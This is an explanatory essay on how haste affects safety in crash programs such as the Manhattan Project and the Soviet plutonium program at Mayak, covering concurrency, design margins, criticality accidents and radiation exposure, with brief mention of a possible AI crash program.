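# Safety in emergency technology crash programs and what it suggests for AI

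## What a crash program is and how haste affects safety

In a crash program, a government or company gives a project exceptional money, priority and authority so that a technology is ready much sooner than normal. Its sponsors accept waste, and sometimes danger, because they believe delay is more dangerous. The phrase spread through the American military during the Second World War, when laboratories built small batches of radar sets by hand before any factory line was ready, and called this working on a "crash" basis. Governments have since run missile, spacecraft and vaccine programs in much the same way. Some writers now expect a crash program for artificial intelligence (AI). In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked at what point a state could reach human-level AI years early by spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

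The effect of a crash program on safety is hard to determine because the people doing the work have less time but get resources they would otherwise never have.

### Crash programs and ordinary hurry

A crash program is hurried, like a team that works weekends to meet a launch date. It also has first claim on scarce people and materials, a budget that would look reckless in ordinary times, leaders who can override normal procedure, and a deadline set by a threat, with little regard for how hard the work is.

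Levin and Maas offer a rough yardstick for how much a crash program spends. The United States spent about 0.4 percent of its national income on the Manhattan Project at its peak, and the same share on the Apollo Moon program at its peak. In 2020 that share would have been some $80 billion a year. The Large Hadron Collider, a comparable feat of engineering that was not a race against a rival, cost about $475 million a year to build. Total spending is a poor guide, because a slow program can eventually cost more than a crash program. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, put the Manhattan Project at $22 billion over five years and Apollo at $98 billion over fourteen, in 2008 dollars. American energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s cost $118 billion, but over 35 years, and observers generally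 rate it the least successful of the three. The yardstick is probably too strict for medicine, where a program can have emergency priority and authority at a much smaller share of national income.

### Three ways to save time

Suppose an army wants a new protective mask. Design takes six months. Testing takes twelve months, with six in the laboratory followed by a six-month field trial. Building the factory takes six months, and making the first batch takes four. The steps take 28 months if done one after another. The table shows how each way of shortening this invented schedule would change it.

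| Plan | Testing (months) | Factory construction | First batch | Masks in use from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 6–18 | 18–24 | 24–28 | month 28 |
| Parallel working | 6–18 | 6–12 | 18–22 | month 22 |
| Concurrency | 6–18 | 6–12 | 12–16 | month 16 |
| No field trial | 6–12 | 12–18 | 18–22 | month 22 |

Parallel working means doing at the same time steps that normally follow one another, without dropping any. The army pays for the factory while testing is still going on. If the mask fails, the factory is scrap, but nobody has breathed through an untested mask, because every result is in before production starts. The added risk is mostly financial. (Mostly, because a general who has already paid for a factory has a reason to read borderline results kindly.)

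Concurrency means producing or fielding a system before its development and testing end. Here, soldiers start wearing the mask in month 16, while the field trial runs until month 18. Developers still get all the information, but they get the last of it after people have begun to rely on the product. If testers find a cracked seal in month 17, the army has to recall masks already in use, whereas under parallel working it would only have had to change a drawing.

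Dropping the field trial saves six months, the same as parallel working, and costs nothing, which makes it tempting when money is short. It is also the only one of the three ways to save time that removes information about risk outright. An army that skipped the trial and also built its factory early would have masks in month 16, as under concurrency, but would get no trial result in month 18 that could reveal a problem.

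More money lets people work in parallel only if the job can be divided. Levin and Maas call this the "surface area" of a problem, meaning how readily many people can work on parts of it at once. They argue that probably no amount of money spent in 1932 would have produced an atomic bomb by 1935, because nobody could yet list the sub-problems. By the 1940s the work was largely construction, and two production sites took around 80 percent of the spending, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*. A program that starts rushing too early can do little in parallel, so it can meet its deadline only by fielding the technology early or leaving things out. It may not even save time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for the US Congress, found that some weapon programs had entered a rapid pathway with technology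 that needed longer to develop, and blamed this for slower delivery.

### What concurrency costs

The best attempt to measure concurrency comes from Glass (1988), in *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office. Glass looked at initial operational testing, in which troops try out production-standard equipment under realistic conditions, and asked what share of it remained when managers approved production. If testing runs from time *t*₁ to time *t*₂ and approval comes at time *p*, then

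concurrency = (*t*₂ − *p*) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × 100.

If the mask's whole test period counts as operational testing, its score is (18 − 12) / (18 − 6) × 100, or 50 percent. Glass called scores of 66 percent or more "high", and 13 of the 31 major weapon programs he surveyed reached that level.

He could compare plan and outcome for 14 American weapons of the 1970s. Unit costs ended at 288 percent of the original estimate on average in the high-concurrency group, 233 percent in the middle group and 193 percent in the low one. Delays did not follow the same order. They were 49 percent of the planned length in the high group, 71 percent in the middle and 59 percent in the low. Concurrency had a correlation of 0.38 with cost growth and 0.12 with delay, but with only 14 programs, a correlation below about 0.53 could easily be chance. An earlier review of 62 programs by the Defense Science Board, a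 Pentagon advisory panel, had found no correlation between concurrency and cost, schedule or performance.

This is weaker reassurance than it seems, because Glass measured money and time, not injuries. His sample also held only weapons that reached the troops, so it could not include failures like the Army's DIVAD anti-aircraft gun. DIVAD went into production well before its tests were complete, and the tests raised doubts about whether it worked at long range. The program ended in 1985, after the Army had bought 146 of the guns.

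GAO's *Missile Defense* (2012) uses a wider definition, which also covers building a product around immature technology, and describes committing to production before development is complete as a high-risk strategy. It also points out that once a production line is running, there is pressure to keep it running, an effect that no correlation would pick up. Stopping the line would idle workers and break contracts, so a bad test result is less likely to halt production.

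Design margin, which is capacity beyond the calculated need, can protect against errors and surprises even on a short schedule. If nobody knows how fast the mask's filter clogs, making it twice the calculated size allows for much of that uncertainty. That margin can be lost, however, because a late change that adds weight might lead someone to propose a smaller filter. Delayed harm is injury that appears long after exposure, such as cancer from radiation. Even the full 28-month schedule would miss it, and only long follow-up of the people exposed will find it.

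### How haste weakens safety

The effects of haste are easier to measure directly in drug regulation than in weapons development. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea approved 18.64 percent of their drugs in December, more than double the average for other months, although no rule required this. The December drugs later drew about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved at other times.

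Popular drugs collect more reports because more people take them, so the three economists controlled for market size in the American data, and the pattern held. It also appeared before Thanksgiving in the United States, but not in Europe that week. Companies did not seem to be timing risky applications to take advantage of lax review in December. Workload mattered too, since each December drug drew about 10 percent more reports when December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher. Using rough assumptions, Cohen and colleagues estimated that the rush led to between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They could not count the patients whom faster approval helped, so they left open whether the rush did harm on balance.

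The evidence on formal deadlines is weaker. Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a legal deadline at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a 14 percent chance of later safety problems, compared with 3 percent for other drugs. The FDA disputed the data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted to missing "four or five" serious warnings and raised the comparison figure to 5 percent, but stood by the link. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, found clear errors and missing confounders in a later paper by Carpenter's group. The stronger December result concerns ordinary haste, without an emergency or special authority, so it shows the effect of a deadline when nothing compensates for it.

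Deadlines can lead to harm by overloading people, since tired workers and inspectors miss things. They can also lead to harm by putting people on work they do not know, which happens when a program grows faster than it can train staff or when oversight staff are cut. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) describes the effects of such a cut. After a May 2025 order to shrink the Pentagon's independent testing office, which oversaw 173 weapon programs, the remaining staff told auditors that they had taken on more programs, or programs outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Defense News, in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, noted that this is a risk and that the auditors had confirmed no actual case.

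Late changes also cause problems. When testers find a fault after production has begun, engineers must correct both the design and the finished units, and the correction may get less testing than the part it replaces.

On a tight schedule, one engineer with a doubt holds up everyone, and managers can start to demand proof that the system is dangerous instead of proof that it is safe. In a 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower version of this shift. She called it the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a known departure from the rules because it has not yet caused a disaster. Engineers notice something the design did not allow for, review it, judge it tolerable and carry on. The next time, they compare the anomaly with the last one they accepted instead of with the original specification. Each step is small,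 and the standard falls without anyone deciding to lower it.

In *Reflections on safety*, a former spacecraft test engineer recalls the physicist Richard Feynman's complaint that shuttle managers took each successful flight as evidence of safety and even treated the erosion of a seal as a safety factor. This design margin was false because the seal should not have eroded at all.

Schedule pressure is only part of the explanation. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, in Columbia Magazine, also lists poor communication and workplace culture. Vaughan also found knowledge scattered among groups that tended to keep it to themselves, and a habit of explaining away unwelcome results, according to *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a notice on the patient-safety website PSNet. A longer deadline would not have fixed either problem. Secret crash programs seem especially prone to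 the first, because they divide knowledge on purpose.

### How urgency can help

The same emergency that shortens the schedule can also bring money for safeguards that a normal program would never get. That money can fund a second design in case the first fails, or enough test equipment that nobody has to wait for it. The emergency also attracts talent. The American wartime research agency reimbursed overheads so generously that universities and firms were willing to lend their best people. Attention from senior officials helps too. A minister who asks about the program every week can settle in a day a dispute that would otherwise last for months, and can hear an objection that middle managers would have suppressed, provided someone dares to raise it.

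Glass adds some less obvious advantages. Design engineers work beside production staff and catch problems earlier, and a tight schedule discourages people from tinkering with a design that already works. He also counts fewer management reviews as an advantage, since each review is a chance for somebody to disturb the budget. That is a doubtful advantage for safety, because a review may be the only time an outsider looks at the design.

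### Questions to ask of each program

A real threat can justify risks that an imagined one cannot, so it matters what deadline a crash program faced and whether that deadline was real. A program may keep racing a rival that has already dropped out.

Which safeguards did the program keep, and which did it cut? A safeguard here is any rule, device, test, reviewer or reserve meant to prevent or limit harm. Even a reckless program usually keeps some safeguards, and its choice of which to keep shows which dangers its leaders took seriously.

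Stop authority is a person's or body's recognized power to halt work on safety grounds. It is most effective when combined with independent oversight, meaning review by people who do not answer to those responsible for the schedule. If nobody ever used the authority, or if its holder would have lost it by using it, it may not have been real.

Crash programs differ in who bears the harm and when it appears. The people who set the pace often don't wear the mask or live downwind of the plant. A program whose injuries take twenty years to surface will look safe for most of that time, including while others are copying it.

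### Limits of the method

Historical cases are better evidence of how a safeguard held or failed than of how often haste causes accidents. One reason is that nobody runs the same program again at a slower pace for comparison. Glass pointed out that when the Pentagon proposed a concurrent weapon, it did not also submit a slower plan. Even well-documented programs therefore lack a benchmark.

The cases are also few, and people remember the ones that worked. Levin and Maas list five large projects as the closest precedents for an AI sprint, and all five succeeded. Their footnotes mention another, the Strategic Computing Initiative. The Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year on it from 1983 to 1993, trying to build something like human-level AI, but misjudged how close that goal was. The project was small compared with Apollo, and few people outside the field have heard of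 it.

Secrecy distorts the record further. Weapon programs classify their accidents, sometimes for decades, and a file may list no injuries simply because nobody was allowed to record them.

Accident counts also need a denominator, such as flights, doses or years of work. Shuttle managers put the chance of losing a vehicle on a flight at 1 in 100,000, and engineers put it at 1 in 100. The shuttle flew 135 times and lost two vehicles with their crews, a rate of 1 in 67.5. Most crash programs never repeat anything that many times. Ten flights without a death are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true risk as high as about one in four per flight.

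## The Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1946

The Manhattan Project was an American effort, with British help, to build an atomic bomb before Germany could, though the German program turned out to be far smaller. It had enough money to try several methods at once. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) notes that the project's engineers had two very different weapons, one of uranium and one of plutonium, ready within three days of each other.

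The Army spread the work across the country. Factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. Scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed the bombs. General Leslie Groves commanded the project. The Manhattan District, a branch of the Army Corps of Engineers, reported to him and ran nearly everything except Los Alamos. The District counted hours worked as well as injuries, so its injury rate can be calculated, unlike that of most crash programs.

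### Who answered for safety

The Manhattan District (1947) described its safety program in a volume of its official history. The District hired its first safety engineer in August 1942, the month it was formed. Safety engineers only gave advice. The officers in charge of construction or operations were fully responsible for safety, and a 1945 directive forbade them to delegate enforcement to the engineers. The officers who could change the work were therefore responsible for its accidents, but they were also responsible for the schedule, and the engineers could not stop work on their own authority.

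Contracts required each main contractor to run an accident prevention program and answer for its subcontractors' accidents. A contractor with 1,000 workers, or fewer if the work was unusually dangerous, had to employ a full-time safety engineer. The District generally put one of its own safety engineers at any site with more than about 400 employees. After every death, a board of officers, engineers and safety staff investigated and recommended changes. The District reported that it never had to use its contractual powers to enforce safety, or threaten to. That may mean the contractors cooperated well, but it also means the powers were never tested on a contractor that refused.

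This safety work cost about $2.8 million up to June 1945, or a dollar per employee per month. The United States spent $1.8 billion on the bomb in the last three years of the project, according to Ord's figures, so safety accounted for roughly 0.15 percent. The government's safety staff peaked at 72 people, including 15 who gave driving tests.

Some of the hazards came directly from haste. Builders worked on four levels of a structure at once, so safety staff enforced hard-hat areas, closed off floor openings and scheduled dangerous jobs so that nobody was working underneath. At one site a crew took the very unusual step of putting up steel at night, under lighting arranged to leave no shadows. Safeguards could speed up the work. One contractor had men cleaning dust from overhead beams without safety lines. Once they had belts and lines, they moved so much faster that the job needed half as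 many people.

### The accident record

In the summary of its history, the Manhattan District put the hours worked between January 1943 and June 1945 at 847,883,796. The main text has 547,883,796, and this is the correct figure, because it equals the sum of the hours for construction (345,842,753), plant and laboratory operations (185,650,095) and government staff (16,390,948). The District recorded 3,879 disabling injuries in that time, meaning injuries that killed, maimed or kept somebody off work the next day. The injury rate per million hours was therefore

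3,879 × 1,000,000 / 547,883,796 = 7.08.

The wrong total would have lowered it to 4.57. The 62 deaths come to 0.11 per million hours worked, or about 23 a year for every 100,000 people working 2,000 hours each.

The counts and hours cover the same workforce, the whole District except Los Alamos and ordinary suppliers on fixed-price contracts. Two later accounts, Wellerstein's *How to die at Los Alamos* (2015) and the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Article on Deaths during the Manhattan Project*, attribute the 62 deaths to Oak Ridge and Hanford alone, but the District's table also includes laboratories and plants in Chicago, Detroit, New York and elsewhere.

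The District also said that its injury rates averaged 62 percent below those of private industry, and that its safety program had saved 94 lives and prevented 9,200 injuries. It calculated the last two figures by multiplying its hours worked by national rates from the Department of Labor, then subtracting the deaths and injuries it had recorded.

| Measure | Expected at national rates | Recorded | Reduction |
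|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 156 | 62 | 60% |
| Disabling injuries | 13,103 | 3,879 | 70% |
| Days of work lost | 1,431,889 | 617,262 | 57% |

The reductions average within half a point of 62 percent, which is probably where that figure came from, although no single reduction is 62 percent. The claims are therefore consistent with one another. The safety program may not deserve all the credit, though, because the comparison assumes that without it the District would have been as dangerous as the average private employer.

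The District's construction had a better safety record than even the Corps of Engineers' new military construction, a much tougher standard than private construction. In 1944, private construction had 27.70 disabling injuries per million hours, the Corps had 10.51, and the District had 6.50. At the Corps' yearly rates, the District's builders would have suffered about 3,790 injuries and 108 deaths, but they suffered 2,358 injuries and 54 deaths. The District's plants and laboratories compare less favorably with the Army's Ordnance Department, whose operations had a lower injury rate in every year of the comparison (6.50 against 8.09 in 1944), although its death rate was higher.

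Los Alamos accounted for only about 5 percent of the project's employment, but leaving it out makes the safety record look slightly better. Wellerstein found a list of 24 deaths there between early 1943 and September 1946. Twelve fall within the District's period, including a boy who drowned in a pond and a soldier whose comrade accidentally shot him in his sleep. About eight people died at work, for instance when a ditch collapsed or a stack of steel fell. At the District's death rate, a workforce of that size would have had about three deaths. The numbers are small and the comparison is rough. Even with eight more deaths, the project's total would have been far below the 156 expected at national rates.

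### How secrecy changed inspection

In peacetime, state labor inspectors and the company that insured a factory's workers against injury could both visit the factory, and the insurer had its own money at stake. The Manhattan District turned both away from most of its sites. Secrecy also cut contractors' project staff off from their parent companies' safety departments. The District bundled its orders for safety posters and sent them through the Corps' headquarters so that the supplier could not work out the sites' size or location.

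The District replaced outside inspectors with its own and assured state agencies and insurers that conditions were safe. Because its staff could not freely circulate written warnings about secret processes, they carried lessons from site to site in person. Independent oversight was strongest in the towns the District built for its workers, where the hazards were most familiar. Experts from the National Safety Council, a private organization, surveyed the schools, homes and roads there, and the District adopted about 95 percent of their recommendations.

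It was weaker in the laboratories. The District admitted that, with research so secret and so new, its staff could not always foresee the hazards. University laboratories had little experience of industrial accidents and supervised people loosely. One of the worst records belonged to a small research operation in Iowa, which never had more than 185 employees. Its rate in 1943 and 1944 was 61.76 injuries per million hours, against 8.51 for District operations as a whole. (A generous leave policy inflated the Iowa figure, because it turned minor injuries into lost days.)

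Secrecy extended even to the cause of a fatal explosion at the Philadelphia Navy Yard on September 2, 1944. Two engineers, Peter Bragg and Douglas Meigs, were trying to unblock a tube in a pilot plant for enriching uranium when the tube burst. Steam mixed with uranium hexafluoride and showered them with hydrofluoric acid, which killed both within minutes. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Accidents* (2014) reports that Groves suppressed the details and that even the Philadelphia coroner never learned the real cause of death. Nobody told the firemen, or the sailors on a battleship 200 yards away, that a toxic cloud had reached them. An outside inquiry might have warned other people who handled the same chemical, but nobody outside the project knew there was anything to investigate.

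### Hanford's shutdown systems and spare channels

The chemical company DuPont designed and built the Hanford plant. The plant's first large reactor, called B, was a 36-foot cube of graphite pierced by tubes of uranium fuel and cooled by river water. It was designed to produce more than a million times the power of the first experimental reactor in Chicago. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, there was no time to build another pilot plant or rigorously test the solutions to many problems that engineers had never faced.

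DuPont compensated partly with redundancy. A reactor runs because each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others, and boron stops this by absorbing neutrons. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Safety* (2014) describes 29 boron-tipped rods hanging above the reactor, ready to drop into it in an emergency. If they failed to fall, operators could pour in a boron solution. This was a valuable backup because the liquid could flow even if the rods jammed. It would probably have ruined the reactor for good, but the planners accepted that loss in the worst case. Engineers later replaced the solution with small boron balls that could be recovered afterwards. The museum counts three fail-safes, but because the balls replaced the solution, the rods had only one backup at any given time.

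The reactor started up in late September 1944 but soon shut down on its own, which baffled its operators. The cause was xenon-135, a gas that forms as the fuel burns and absorbs neutrons very strongly. As xenon built up, the chain reaction faded. Once the xenon had decayed, the reaction started again and the cycle repeated. The smaller, earlier reactors had not run at high enough power to reveal the problem.

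DuPont had already built in the remedy, which was extra fuel channels. The physicist John Wheeler recalled, in an account published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, that the planned reactor had 1,500 channels and that he and George Graves, a DuPont manager, warned that it would very likely fall short of its intended power. The company raised the number to 2,004. It had to act quickly because shielding blocks drilled for the old layout were about to ship, but Wheeler judged the lost time acceptable. In an interview kept by the same museum, Graves called the extra channels "a safety factor against misadventure". Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up* credits another DuPont man, Worthington, and says that a one-third margin was normal in chemical engineering.

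The accounts disagree about who deserves the credit, but they agree that the margin was deliberate. Some scientists had objected to it and complained that DuPont was too cautious, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website. Adding fuel to the spare channels allowed the reactor to overpower the xenon. According to *Physics Today*, it reached steady power with about 1,950 channels. If that is right, the reactor needed some 450 of the 504 extra channels, and a 25% margin would have been too small.

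The spare channels protected the plutonium supply more than anyone's health, but they are still a good example of design margin on a rushed project. DuPont's engineers only had to assume that something unforeseen would go wrong, without predicting xenon itself, and pay for the extra channels before the reactor was built.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If the fusion heated the surrounding air faster than it could cool, the reaction would spread around the world. Oppenheimer took a train from Berkeley to consult Arthur Compton, the physicist he reported to. Compton later wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run such a risk, so by his own account he would have been prepared to stop the program.

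Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain the calculation, which Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out in a classified report in 1946. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they can release up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. The fragments share this with nearby nuclei, which could keep the reaction going, but some of it passes to electrons. These give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and since air is transparent to X-rays, that energy escapes. The balance can be written as

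safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production.

The reaction can sustain itself only if the factor falls below 1.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three men chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In one version, they assumed that two nuclei would react whenever they touched. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at the hottest, according to the report, as quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*. That is a small margin, but it applied only around 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees. To heat enough air that far, a fission bomb would have had to burn more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, while the first test bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

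That report came a year after the test. Beforehand, the project relied on estimates by a few physicists, chiefly Hans Bethe, who put the probability very low. Measurements at Oak Ridge in the 1950s later showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller's group had assumed.

Ord credits the scientists for checking, but criticizes how they did it. Secrecy ruled out external review, and the people doing the calculations wanted the bomb to go ahead. He compares the check with the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954. Its designers expected 5 megatons and got about three times as much, because they had assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. If experts could be that wrong about a bomb they had studied for longer, he argues, nobody should have put the chance of a serious error in the ignition work below 1 percent. He suggests that a second team could have analyzed the problem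 separately and a "red team" could have argued against going ahead.

The comparison is fair only up to a point, because the Castle Bravo team left out a reaction that mattered, whereas the ignition team overstated the reaction it feared most. An ordinary numerical slip would therefore probably have done no harm, and only a process that nobody had thought of could have made the answer wrong. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that Teller's group acknowledged this possibility when it mentioned a "distant probability" that burning might spread in a more complicated way. The paper also casts doubt on a story that Compton had set a limit of three chances in a million and that the calculated risk came out just below it. It is hard to see how any such calculation could have produced that number. By March 1946, eight months after the first explosion, readers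 outside the project could follow an expert discussion of the question by Bethe (1946) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

### The deaths of Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin

Los Alamos physicists took much less care with experiments on their own workbenches. To find out how much uranium or plutonium would sustain a chain reaction, they stacked pieces of it by hand or surrounded it with material that reflected escaping neutrons back in. An assembly that can just sustain a chain reaction is called critical. Slightly beyond that point, the reaction can grow too fast for anyone to respond.

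Several warnings came before anyone died. Shortly before the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion, in July 1945, the physicist Robert Wilson watched a colleague stack uranium cubes on a wooden table with a single neutron counter, then noticed that the counter was not working. A few more cubes could have been lethal. APS News' *May 21, 1946* (2014) recounts that Wilson complained angrily to Oppenheimer but let the matter drop because he had to leave for the test site the next day. He came to believe that he might have saved two lives by pursuing it.

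On June 4, 1945, three people received radiation doses when water in a tank seeped between blocks of uranium and made them critical. Hayes compiled *A Summary of Accidents and Incidents Involving Radiation in Atomic Energy Activities* for the Atomic Energy Commission, the project's civilian successor, and found no sign that anyone had considered nuclear safety when planning the experiment. The valves for filling and draining the tank were at least 15 feet apart, and the supervisor was out of the room when the experiment began.

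On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was working at night, alone except for a guard. He was building a wall of tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium core when he saw from his instruments that the next brick would make the assembly supercritical. As he moved the brick away, he dropped it onto the assembly. He took the pile apart by hand, which added to his radiation dose, and died 25 days later.

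A special committee then wrote new rules. At least two people had to be present, and they had to plan each experiment in advance, including what to do if it went wrong. Two instruments had to give audible readings. Everyone involved had to agree that the procedure was safe, and work had to stop if anyone disagreed. The committee also considered machines that would do the work by remote control, but treated them as a long-term project, and not everyone wanted them.

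Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment on May 21, 1946, with seven other people in the room. He was lowering a hollow half-sphere of beryllium, a metal that reflects neutrons, over the same plutonium core, with one edge propped on a screwdriver. The physicist Enrico Fermi had told him he would be "dead within a year" if he kept working like that. The screwdriver slipped and the shell dropped. Slotin pulled it off, but he had already received a fatal dose of radiation, and he died nine days later.

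Japan had announced its surrender a week before Daghlian's accident and nine months before Slotin's, so neither man was racing to finish a wartime bomb. Slotin was still under some pressure, because he was due to leave for the bomb tests at Bikini Atoll and was training someone to take over his work. But no enemy set that timetable, and postponing the demonstration would have done little harm.

A better explanation is that wartime habits continued after the war. In a letter reproduced in the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*, the physicist Philip Morrison told a friend that Slotin had died in "the usual hasty and not-much planned experiment". The word "usual" suggests the normalization of deviance, in which people who had improvised under a real deadline, and had mostly got away with it, kept improvising once the deadline was gone. Deadline pressure can hardly explain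 the deaths directly, but it probably helped to form the habit. Los Alamos was also outside the District's safety program, though there is no evidence that the District's engineers would have caught a problem in physics.

A week after the accident, Raemer Schreiber, who had been in the room, wrote a memo that Malenfant reproduces in *Criticality Safety*. Schreiber insisted that Slotin had not been criminally negligent and had nominally followed the rules. He wrote that Slotin had put in wedges to catch the shell if it slipped, but that they failed. (Hayes wrote that Slotin had taken the spacers out.) Schreiber added that enough observers were present and that they had agreed to the procedure by keeping silent. So the observers had the right to object but did not use it, perhaps because they would have had to interrupt the laboratory's expert.

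Schreiber doubted that another set of rules would prevent the next accident. He wanted each plan sent in advance to several people, any of whom could veto it, and observers whose only job was to stop anything that looked dangerous. He also suggested moving people to other work as soon as they stopped being nervous. He was wary of relying on remote control alone, because Slotin had ended the reaction with his hands, and a machine would need a safety device that worked as fast.

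Los Alamos stopped hands-on assembly at once and moved its operators about a quarter of a mile away. People still made mistakes. In April 1952 two crew members made the same algebra error and skipped a required plot of the data that would have revealed it. They added one disk of nuclear material too many, and the assembly ran out of control and gave off a puff of smoke, which the crew saw on a television screen. Nobody was hurt. Hayes reported that this kind of experiment had caused no excessive exposures since the remotely operated machines arrived. Unlike the committee's 1945 checklist, distance protected people even when they broke the rules.

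### Delayed harm and harm to outsiders

The District's statistics counted injuries that kept someone off work, so they could not include a cancer that appeared twenty years later. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Operational accidents and radiation exposure experience* covers a longer period but also leaves out such cancers, because it counts deaths from accidents. It lists 321 of these deaths from 1943 to 1975, only three of them from whole-body radiation.

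Stafford Warren, the project's medical chief, thought that "normal industrial practices were good enough". According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he believed that only proof of prompt and obvious biological damage justified stricter standards. That test would miss delayed harm. Laboratories that handled plutonium still required masks and gloves, banned eating, and swabbed workers' noses to check for inhaled dust. The usual limit for external radiation was 0.1 roentgen a day, or 25 roentgens over 250 working days. That is about five times what American rules now permit in a year, though far less than many Soviet plutonium workers later received. Radiation detectors were so scarce in 1944 that Los Alamos began to develop its own.

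Secrecy made it harder to act on the readings. Emily Strasser, commenting on Wellerstein's article, quoted a project memo of July 1945 about workers exposed to occupational hazards. Its writer said that rotating them to other jobs was vital to their health, but feared it would "invite suspicion and doubt in the minds of others". He also worried that morale would suffer if people learned their health was at risk.

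At Hanford, urgency directly increased the harm to outsiders. Used reactor fuel contains iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland and loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Storing the fuel longer before dissolving it would have removed most of the danger but delayed plutonium production. Operators dissolved it early, and in 1945 the plant released more than half a million curies of iodine into the air. Cows ate contaminated grass, and children drank their milk. The government did not disclose the scale of the releases until 1986. A large federal study later found no link between people's estimated doses and thyroid disease, although doses from so long ago are hard to reconstruct.

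The Trinity test spread fallout over ranches and villages in New Mexico. The Army had monitors in the field and trucks ready for an evacuation, but it warned no residents and evacuated none. As a cover story, it said an ammunition dump had exploded. Within days Warren advised Groves to hold any further test of this kind at a site with nobody living within 150 miles. In 2020 researchers at the National Cancer Institute estimated that the fallout had caused, or would cause, several hundred cancers, mostly of the thyroid. Congress did not extend compensation to these New Mexicans until 2025.

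The project's doctors also harmed people to protect its workers. They could measure plutonium in urine, but did not know how to calculate from that how much was in the body. To find out, they and their successors injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients between April 1945 and July 1947. The first was Ebb Cade, a construction worker at Oak Ridge who was in the hospital after a car crash. In 1993, the reporter Eileen Welsome revealed several of the patients' names in the Albuquerque Tribune. A presidential advisory committee concluded in 1995 that, with one possible exception, the patients had not known they were part of an experiment that offered them no medical benefit, and so were unlikely to have consented.

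## The Soviet plutonium program, 1945 to 1953

The Soviet Union made its first plutonium at Chelyabinsk-40, a secret site in the southern Urals that is now the Mayak Production Association. No other crash program comes as close to repeating Hanford. Mayak used a similar reactor to make plutonium for the same kind of bomb, but under a very different government.

On August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Joseph Stalin set up a committee to build the bomb (Holloway 2004, *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*). Lavrenty Beria, who also oversaw the secret police, chaired it. Stalin wanted atomic weapons "in the shortest possible time", according to a 1992 working paper by Cochran and Norris. The American monopoly that Stalin feared was real, though nobody can know whether the United States would have used it against him.

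*Making the Russian Bomb* (Cochran, Norris and Bukharin, 1995) describes a site modeled on Hanford. The official American account of the Manhattan Project came out in Russian in March 1946 and became a basic textbook for Soviet engineers. Like Hanford's B reactor, the site's first reactor, called A, was made of graphite and cooled by water, but it was smaller. It had 1,168 fuel and control channels, compared with 2,004 in B, and a planned power of 100 megawatts, compared with 250.

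Some 70,000 inmates of 12 labor camps reportedly built the complex. When prisoners who had worked on secret nuclear sites finished their sentences, the authorities sent them into permanent exile in Magadan, in the far east, so that they could not reveal where the sites were, according to The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*. The dose records and later health studies cover the plant's employees but not the prisoners who built it.

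### Doses and limits

A rem is a unit of radiation dose weighted by its effect on the body. Health studies often use the gray, which measures the energy the body absorbs. For gamma rays, the main source of external radiation at Mayak, 100 rem is about 1 gray, or 1,000 milligrays (mGy). A dose of 250 to 650 rem received all at once would kill about half the people exposed. The same dose spread over a year is much less likely to kill quickly but still raises the risk of cancer.

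From 1948, the official limit at Mayak was 0.1 rem per six-hour shift, or about 30 rem a year. Cochran and Norris report that the average worker at the A reactor received 93.6 rem in 1949. At the separation plant, where workers dissolved used fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, the average peaked at 113.3 rem in 1951, nearly four times the annual limit.

Later studies followed the Mayak worker cohort, the 25,757 people hired between 1948 and 1982 at the reactors, the separation plant, the plutonium metal plant and two support departments. The doses in these studies look much lower. The table converts all doses to milligrays.

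| Measure | Who it covers | Dose (mGy) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per year, from 1948 | Each worker | about 300 |
| Average for 1949 | A reactor | 936 |
| Average for 1951 | Separation plant | 1,133 |
| Average per year until 1953 | Three main types of plant | around 200 or higher |
| Average career total | Cohort members hired 1948–53 | 690 |
| Average career total | Whole cohort | 354 |

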